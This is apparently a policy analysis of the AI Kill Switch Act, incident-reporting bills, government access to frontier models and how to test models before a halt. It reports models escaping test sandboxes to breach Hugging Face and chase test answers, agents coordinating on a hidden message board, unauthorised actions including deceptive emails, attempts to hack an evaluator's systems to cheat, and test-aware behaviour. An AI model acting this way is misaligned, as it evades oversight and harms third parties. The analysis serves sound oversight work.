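Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If Congress doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce it in January. Its prospects may be better then, because Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post. Lieu also plans to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of the year, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026).

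The version before the U.S. House of Representatives applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at current American cloud prices. A company comes under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
- it offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

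Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Few companies will meet the revenue test, as a partner at the law firm Reed Smith says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

A new model has no earnings from the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old on 12 June, so on a literal reading Anthropic could not have met the revenue test through Fable itself. A sensible regulator would add up what a company earns from all its large models, and the sponsors presumably meant that, but the text is unclear. As cloud prices fall, the same training run costs less, so a model of a given ability could drop below the computing test's threshold without becoming any safer. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue would be outside the bill from the beginning.

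CISA could correct some of this. The bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, taking into account national-security capabilities, the burden on small businesses and how a developer makes its weights available. CISA would also have to issue the rules on shutdown capability within those 90 days, but it would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so the guidance could appear three months after the rules. The bill gives CISA no money, posts or special hiring authority for any of this work.

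### The four kinds of covered incident

DHS could issue an order only after a covered incident. The bill defines four kinds, and three of them require no harm at all.

| Kind of incident | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown | Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None |
| Serious harm | The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
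| Concealment | The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| Loss of control | The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |

The bill's examples of loss of control include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes this category as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's text is broader, since an unintended goal is enough whether or not it is risky. The first category is also broad because it does not specify who interferes, so an employee who blocked a shutdown order would create a covered incident even if the model behaved perfectly.

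None of the four applies to events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, but it does not define structured testing.

### From report to order, appeal and penalty

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, which is long for an emergency. In June, the government ordered a halt about a day after hearing of the jailbreak. If DHS relied on these reports, it might first learn of a danger two weeks late, though the bill would also let it issue subpoenas and open its own investigations. Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, addresses reporting separately. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed it as being in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

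The Homeland Security Secretary would issue orders through CISA's director, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred", and could then order action proportionate to it. The bill does not require anyone to test the model before an order is issued. It also sets no standard of proof, no expiry date for orders and no procedure for lifting them.

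The bill's emergency power applies only after something "has occurred". Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praising the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the phrase "credible risk" appears only in the part of the bill about what companies must be technically able to do. CISA would have no clear authority to order a halt if it learned that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon but nobody had yet tried.

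A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify its compliance, and the Secretary would report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This is an improvement on June, when Anthropic had no set way to contest the finding and Congress had to ask what it was based on. However, the officials who issued the order would also decide the request for reconsideration.

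After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's qualifying revenue for a company that only just met the revenue test. DHS could also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

One clause could weaken all of this because a breach caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Legislators often include such clauses so that companies do not pay for paperwork errors, but this one has no exception for emergency orders. If DHS ordered a shutdown and the switch failed because of a software fault, the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch before it owed anything.

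### The June jailbreak

Lieu's office wrote that the bill "addresses the problems" of both the June and July incidents, and of any future model with insufficient guardrails. But the bill's definitions do not cover the June incident. Fable did not resist a shutdown or conceal what it was doing, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. It openly answered a request that its safeguards should have caught.

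The remaining possibility is loss of control. DHS could argue that Anthropic never intended Fable to write exploit code. But Fable was following its user's instructions, so it is a stretch to say it was pursuing a goal of its own. Amazon's researchers were also looking for a way round the safeguards with code they had chosen or prepared, which sounds like structured testing. DHS would therefore have found it very hard to justify an order on 12 June. It could have acted after criminals used the jailbreak to do $100 million of damage, but that would have been too late to prevent the damage.

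The bill would also leave export law unchanged. After another jailbreak, an administration could send another "is informed" letter, and the developer would get none of the bill's protections. Lieu's office complained that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic, but under this bill Commerce would probably have to do so again.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* reports that the models found an unintended route out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and then got into Hugging Face's systems.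 According to Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, the models were trying to get the test answers and took tens of thousands of actions.

OpenAI's security team noticed the activity, and Hugging Face separately detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies shared their findings. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, which reports these details, concludes that the bill would not cover the incident because it happened during a deliberate evaluation.

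DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the models got out, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment and a stranger's servers are not one. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", without mentioning control, and OpenAI's evaluation was still under way. The models' goal is also a problem for DHS's argument, because OpenAI wanted them to do well on the test and they were trying to. OpenAI did not intend them to cheat, but a lawyer could say that only their methods were unauthorised. A court might accept DHS's reading, but an agency would not want to have that question unresolved during an emergency.

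Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the bill would reach one of these models, which was unreleased, because the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The text leaves this unclear. It attaches the condition to the company, and OpenAI sells other large models, so DHS might be able to act on an unreleased one. Kwon and Casper (2026) found similar uncertainty in AI rules that legislators enacted or proposed in 2025, some of which exempt research without making clear where research ends and a company's everyday use of its own model begins.

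Some exclusion for testing is reasonable, because testers deliberately provoke models into bad behaviour and a company that had to report each instance to DHS might test less. The bill could keep that protection and still cover the Hugging Face breach if the exclusion ended whenever a model affected a system outside the test.

### A harmless concealment

Suppose a company lets a hosted model work on its software unattended while a monitoring program reads the model's log. The model creates a temporary file by mistake, deletes it and deliberately leaves both steps out of the log. This causes no harm, but it is a covered incident because the model hid an action from a monitoring mechanism. After learning of it, the developer would have 15 days to tell DHS, and the Secretary would have the legal basis for an order. Hiding an "intention" also counts, but the bill does not explain how anyone would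 establish what a model intended.

Because an order must be proportionate, a Secretary who shut down a model with millions of users over a deleted file would probably lose in court, although the model could be offline for weeks before the judges ruled. The bill also excuses trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days. That would help a developer that had failed to report the deleted file, but the deletion would still be a covered incident.

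Collecting such reports could be useful, because a model that hides small things from its monitor may later hide large ones, and an agency that waited for harm would miss the warning. That is a reason for a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for a halt, but the bill uses one definition for both. If developers applied the definition literally, CISA might receive many reports like the one about the temporary file and would have to find the serious ones with its existing staff.

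## How an agency learns of a danger: model access and incident reports

An agency can find a danger by examining a model or hear about it from someone who has seen the model misbehave. In both of the summer's cases, the news came from a company. Amazon's chief executive mentioned the Fable 5 jailbreak on a call, and OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. No federal AI law required either company to do so.

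### Seven kinds of access

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted "access to all the models". DiMolfetta points out that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one for security testing. The agency would learn something different about a model's dangers from each. The table lists kinds of access roughly from least to most burdensome for the developer.

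| What the agency gets | What it can establish | What it would miss otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | What any customer can make the model do, with or without a jailbreak | Dangers already in customers' hands |
| Early use before release | The same, while the developer can still delay the launch | The chance to act before the public has the model |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed | Abilities that refusals hide |
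| The reasoning text that many models write before they answer | Clues to why a model acted, such as a suspicion that it was in a test | Deception behind an ordinary-looking answer |
| Logs of real use | What users and AI agents have actually done | Misuse and accidents that no tester thought to try |
| The weights | How the model behaves after further training, and how it works internally | What a thief could turn a stolen copy into |
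| Models in use only inside the company | What the developer's most capable systems do before it plans to sell them | Harm that comes before a release, or without one |

Open-weight models don't fit this order, because anyone can download the weights. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, needed no agreement with the Chinese company DeepSeek to study its models. The centre found significant security flaws in them, as Senator Ted Budd noted in a letter to White House officials (Budd (2026)). But nobody holds a complete log of what people do with their own copies.

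In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking evaluations of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and without some of their usual safeguard classifiers. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. With the classifiers on, the institute might have seen only refusals. However, testing a model without its safeguards cannot show how well they work, which was the question with Fable 5. An agency needs a version without safeguards to judge how bad a failure would be, and the public version to judge how likely one is.

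Logs can show what even a thorough test would miss. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach back to early May, more than ten weeks before the company disclosed it. Agents evaluating an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. An outside tester with one copy of the model and a few days might never have seen this behaviour, because it developed among many agents over time. Customer logs are harder to share, since they contain private conversations and few people would want the NSA reading them in bulk. A developer could instead search those logs on an agency's behalf and hand over only what is relevant to the danger.

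Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model hiding an "intention" would count as a covered incident. The model's reasoning text is probably the best evidence of intention an agency could get. But that text may not reflect what produced the model's answer, so it is more useful as a lead to investigate than as proof.

An agency has the most freedom when it holds a model's weights, because it can run any experiment without the developer watching. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. For most decisions about a halt, an agency could learn enough from a stripped version running on the developer's machines.

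### Testing agreements with five developers

The Commerce Department's centre has testing agreements with five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and the centre later renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

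The centre "frequently" receives models with reduced or missing safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. So the centre regularly gets the first three kinds of access in the table. In its announcement, NIST makes no commitment about reasoning text, customer logs or weights, and does not say which of the five companies supply models with reduced or missing safeguards.

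Meta is not among the five, so a federal tester that relies on these agreements has no guaranteed access to its models. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. It was the third major developer to report such a breach, after OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The June order created a second route, which concerns only hacking ability. In the text that the White House issued, it works like this:

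1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development would pass the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director.
4. If the model passes, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
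5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part in steps 2, 4 and 5, but it cannot opt out of the NSA's judgement. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind its label. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". If a developer does not take part, the NSA may have to wait until the model is released and buy access, as any customer would, before it can test the model.

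The 30-day review was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government may have longer before the public gets the model. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the review may still be too short to find the risks.

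The order does not specify what officials should do if they find something alarming on the twenty-ninth day. It gives them no power to delay a release, and its section on frontier models may not be read as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that disclaimer covers only one section, and another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text.

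On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. Many people think this contradicted the order's spirit. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps, together with the action against Anthropic, amount to licensing in all but name. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Both papers are right about the incentives, because a company that has watched the government take a rival's product offline will hesitate to refuse a request, whatever the order disclaims.

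A separate weakness is that the benchmark tests only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so the Commerce Department's centre would have to catch it under its own agreements.

### The unpublished August framework

Officials showed the finished framework to a small group of companies at the White House on 4 August. Only participating companies will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official said the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

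Public knowledge of the framework comes from anonymous sources and press reports, which Nolan brings together. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, though one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Under it, companies should submit versions as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). The models would stay in high-security environments that log who uses them, and the company's own employees would have limited access during the review.

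A near-launch version is right for testing safeguards, because customers will get something very similar. It comes late for other dangers, because by then a developer may have used the model internally for months. The trouble that led to the Hugging Face breach began during such a period. The limit on employees would address internal use for 30 days at most. Unless it exempts safety staff, it could also hinder the people who would have to fix any problems the reviewers find.

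The framework leaves out open-weight models. The administration wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), and a review might slow that down. But for halting dangerous models, review before release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The government can switch off a hosted model after release, as it did in June, but its only good chance to stop an open-weight model comes before the developer publishes the weights. American developers might have volunteered for review if the framework had covered these models, though Chinese developers probably would not have.

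The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participants (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government produced 132 pages of records within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the result only "very partly" a revelation. There are still no public criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to supply them.

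### What the NSA and CISA have seen

The NSA's access to models before release is unclear. Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the pre-release scheme was running or that any company had submitted a model. According to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta cites, the agency uses a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This use gives its staff practical knowledge of what the model can do. It also gives the agency its own reasons to want models running, even though it judges how dangerous they are. When Commerce restricted Mythos 5 in June, parts of the NSA lost access too.

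By December the agency's influence seemed to reach beyond testing. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports on the agency's efforts during an alarm over encryption and likens them to "a secret regulatory regime".

CISA, which would carry out shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, got access to Mythos Preview, the model that started the debate, later than some other agencies. In April Anthropic had given the model to more than 40 organisations, but not to CISA, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but the NSA was already using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. When CISA got full access in June, the White House's cyber office had still not set clear rules for how it should use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). CISA was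 given access to find flaws in software, not to judge whether the model itself should keep running.

CISA might still hear of dangers from the utilities, banks and technology companies it works with. But Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* cites an industry source who said that cuts and uncertainty at the agency had made it harder to know whom to share threat information with.

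### Incident reports

Representative Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) in June because the country had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong", according to Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. A developer would have seven days to report to the Commerce Secretary after it knew, or reasonably believed, that something reportable had happened. If serious harm was imminent or continuing, it would have to report sooner, and the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders. The bill text, which LegiScan lists, makes these things reportable:

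- a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its testers, get round safeguards or resist shutdown;
- theft of the weights, or an attempt that had a credible prospect of success;
- abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- an unprompted ability to speed up or automate AI research, where this could have serious implications for security;
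- near misses, in which serious harm was likely and only luck or an outsider prevented it.

Because the list includes abilities, an agency could learn of a dangerous one before anyone used it. The bill also covers models that a company has never offered to customers, because it applies to anyone who develops or trains a model that Commerce has designated.

Other legislators have proposed different deadlines. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan House bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, would allow 72 hours, and a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would allow 15 days, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

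| Measure | Status | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent or continuing |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |

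The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. In California, a loss of control or a theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* has no such condition, so a theft would count even if nobody had yet misused the weights. California's law covers internal use better than the federal bill. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, reports must state whether an incident involved a model in use inside the company, and large developers can confidentially submit summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in such use. But those reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state may but need not pass them to the federal government.

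H.R. 9477 would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill excludes behaviour that comes solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to leave the test and attack an outside company. The exclusion also does not apply if the behaviour suggests how a model would act once deployed.

It is less clear whether Anthropic would have had to report the June jailbreak. It would have had to report the hacking abilities of Mythos and Fable, and then any "additional material information", which could include a safeguard failure. But Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether Amazon's finding was material.

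The seven-day deadline also depends on what a developer notices. It would not have started if nobody at OpenAI had read the agents' message board in May. H.R. 9477 puts the duty to report on developers alone, so a contractor that spotted a breach first could tell its client without telling the government. In Meta's case, a testing contractor called Irregular had misconfigured the evaluation that let the model reach the internet.

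A milder bill, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would have NIST consult CISA and set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws. This could help researchers compare problems across companies, but developers could choose not to report embarrassing flaws.

### Whether voluntary access is enough

The case for voluntary access is that companies share more, and sooner, when nobody forces them to. The testing centre's record supports this, since developers have given it unreleased models with the safeguards removed, although no statute required them to. Under a legal duty, they might have handed over only what the statute listed, and only after their lawyers had reviewed it.

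Sharing is voluntary, so a company can stop. Egan and colleagues expect sharing to fall short as companies have more to lose from transparency, and a company has the most to lose when a finding could take a valuable product offline. None of the five developers is known to have cut the centre off over a bad result, but the centre has paused public reports on its model reviews, so outsiders might not hear of a dispute.

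The June order gave AI developers a reason to offer agencies access to their models, but also a reason to keep quiet about incidents. Anthropic made its promises to government testers in the talks that followed, which shows that pressure can produce offers of access. Pressure is less likely to produce candour, because an employee who finds a strange log entry now knows that reporting it can lead to a shutdown. An agency can ask for a model by name, but it cannot ask about a log entry it has never heard of.

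Opponents of mandatory disclosure fear leaks like the one in April, when unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, according to a Reuters report summarised in Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre. Anthropic revoked the access. But this leak happened under the company's own scheme for selective access. It is a good reason to limit how many organisations can run a dangerous model, but a much weaker reason to oppose incident reports, which need not contain the model. A report that described a working jailbreak would be sensitive. H.R. 9477 would require Commerce to protect reports and would exempt them from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would learn little from them.

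The harder objection is that a developer could be punished for what it reports. H.R. 9477 would bar governments from using a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, and would keep the report out of evidence in proceedings against the developer. It would also allow fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to report. But agencies could still use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety, which seems to include ordering a halt, probably the consequence a developer fears most. Redrafting the bill could not remove this problem, because a report that no agency could act on would be useless in an emergency.

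An agency would be safer with sources of information that do not depend on the company's goodwill. Egan and colleagues recommend that officials prepare a plan for mandatory sharing and testing in case the voluntary system fails, and that Congress protect AI whistleblowers better. With that protection, an engineer who came across the agents' message board in May could have told the government without waiting for OpenAI to decide whether to do so.

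## Testing a model and deciding whether the evidence justifies a halt

When a warning reaches an agency, someone has to find out whether the danger is real and whether stopping the model would reduce it. In June 2026 the government issued an order about a day after the warning and published no test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since published a much better example of how to test. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The result is alarming, but it leaves out much of what an official would need to know before ordering a halt.

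### Turning a fear into a test

"Good at hacking" is too vague to test, so evaluators begin by writing down the harm they fear. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. It rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model meets either of these descriptions:

- it finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real critical systems, and builds working attacks on them without human help;
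- given only a broad goal, it devises a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carries it out from start to finish.

AISI's network, Zero Energy, is a fair test of the second description. It is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, modelled on a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its separate Windows account systems for the corporate, management and research sections, its protected internal traffic, and its software that monitors the machines for attacks. AISI's earlier ranges each contained a weak route for models to find. According to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute planted none in Zero Energy.

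Each model started on an attacker's computer that was connected to the network but had no account on it. The model had to gain control of the Windows machines in the research section by recovering a scrambled form of that section's administrator password. AISI gave the models only this objective.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
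| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. That seems right for the second description, but a test on one simulated company cannot establish the first, which concerns many real systems.

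### Choosing a comparison

GPT-5.6 Sol was the control in this experiment. Its failures show that Zero Energy was hard for a recent leading model and that OpenAI's models had improved substantially within months.

An agency considering a halt needs to compare the model with what an attacker would use if it disappeared, so it should test the best models from rival companies and the best open-weight ones. AISI expects to test other developers' models but had reported only on OpenAI's by 1 December. An American official reading the results that day could not have told whether an attacker who lost access to Astra would do just as well with a competitor's model.

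The British and American institutes already made a broader comparison in July, when they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on a benchmark that tests whether a model can build a complete attack from a software flaw it is given. The comparison includes 95 percent confidence intervals, so readers can see which differences might be due to chance.

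Comparing models with each other does not measure how much they help people. According to Zorz, AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. That is the central question for many dangers, because criminals who use a model will usually do some of the work themselves.

### Bringing out what the model can do

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. With too little of it, a dangerous model looks safe. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and let them work for a long time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If AISI had stopped every run at 70 million, it would have recorded roughly half of the model's successes as failures.

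Even a generous token limit may be too low. AISI allowed 100 million tokens when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on earlier ranges, and the model's performance was still improving at the limit. Mythos Preview also failed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence either way about whether it could attack the equipment.

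Elicitation makes a result more useful as a guide to the worst case. Other features of a test can push the result in either direction, and for Zero Energy AISI disclosed many of them:

| Feature of Zero Energy | Likely effect on the estimate of danger |
|---|---|
| No security staff or AI system responding to attacks | Too high for a company with active defenders |
| Windows protections for stored credentials switched off | Too high, since the models were after a credential |
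| No software patches from September 2026 or later | Somewhat too high, though many companies patch slowly |
| A router error that let models pose as machines inside the network | Too high, because they could skip the break-in at the edge |
| No real users and no forgotten old systems | Too low, because attackers exploit both |
| No human helping the model | Too low for a skilled attacker using it as a tool |
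| No cloud services | Unclear, though most real companies rely on them |

The router error is the most troubling of these, because AISI meant the outer machines to be an obstacle. The error probably does not explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same range and failed. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs do not show that it would always get into the network of a company whose router lacked the error.

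### How many runs are enough

Suppose a tester runs a model ten times and never sees the behaviour in question. If the model's true rate is *r*, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *r* is about 26 percent, so ten clean runs rule out only higher rates at 95 percent confidence. For *n* independent clean runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. A hundred clean runs lower the limit to about 3 percent, which is still high for a model that customers use millions of times a day.

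In the July tests that led models to attack real people and organisations, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that an agent took unauthorised action in 10 of those runs, or about 8 percent. At that rate, a team that stopped after ten runs would have had a 43 percent chance of seeing no unauthorised action. The 8 percent figure also combines models that behaved differently, and Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions.

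Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a model has changed. Mythos Preview solved a range called The Last Ones in three of ten tries this spring, and a newer version solved it in six of ten. Two equally good versions would still differ by at least that much, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. AISI notes that the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten tries. This is better evidence of a real improvement than the higher score on The Last Ones.

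The same calculation applies to successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate there is at least 78 percent, at the same level of confidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which puts its rate at 76 percent or more. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

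At the median cost, a hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $17,000, which is little money for a decision of this kind. Time is the tighter limit. The runs would take about two months one after another, so the agency would need to operate many copies of the range at once. More runs also would not correct a mistake common to all of them, such as the router error.

### Testing the safeguards, and getting a second result

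AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. The results are a good guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights, but customers use a version that refuses many requests. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but the model still answers about one request in twelve. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made twenty would get at least one answer 83 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording may refuse similar ones, the company may notice the account, and a clever attacker learns from each refusal. One answer is also far from a completed attack. A typical Zero Energy run lasted 15 hours, and an attacker would need the safeguards to keep failing for much of that time. To judge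 the danger from the public version, an agency should give skilled people the whole task with the safeguards on and see how far they get, rather than rely on the refusal rate for single requests.

Another team should then repeat the work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing contractor Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Both this evaluation and AISI's found that hacking ability rose sharply. However, Irregular worked with OpenAI and used different tasks, so it did not check AISI's result. To check it, a second team would have to run the models on Zero Energy, preferably after examining the network for mistakes such as the one in the router.

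Such mistakes can be hard to spot from a score. AISI once set a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. A team that looked only at the score would have recorded a failure by a weak model and missed the much more worrying behaviour recorded in the logs.

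### When the model suspects a test

Models now often consider that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it would anywhere else, so an agency needs to know how often doing so changes the model's behavior.

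Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that. It examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during the company's behavioural audits and found that the model's belief that it was in a test shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43 percent is hard to use without that information, because it would include both a choice to behave well only because somebody was watching and a choice to ignore an obviously artificial instruction.

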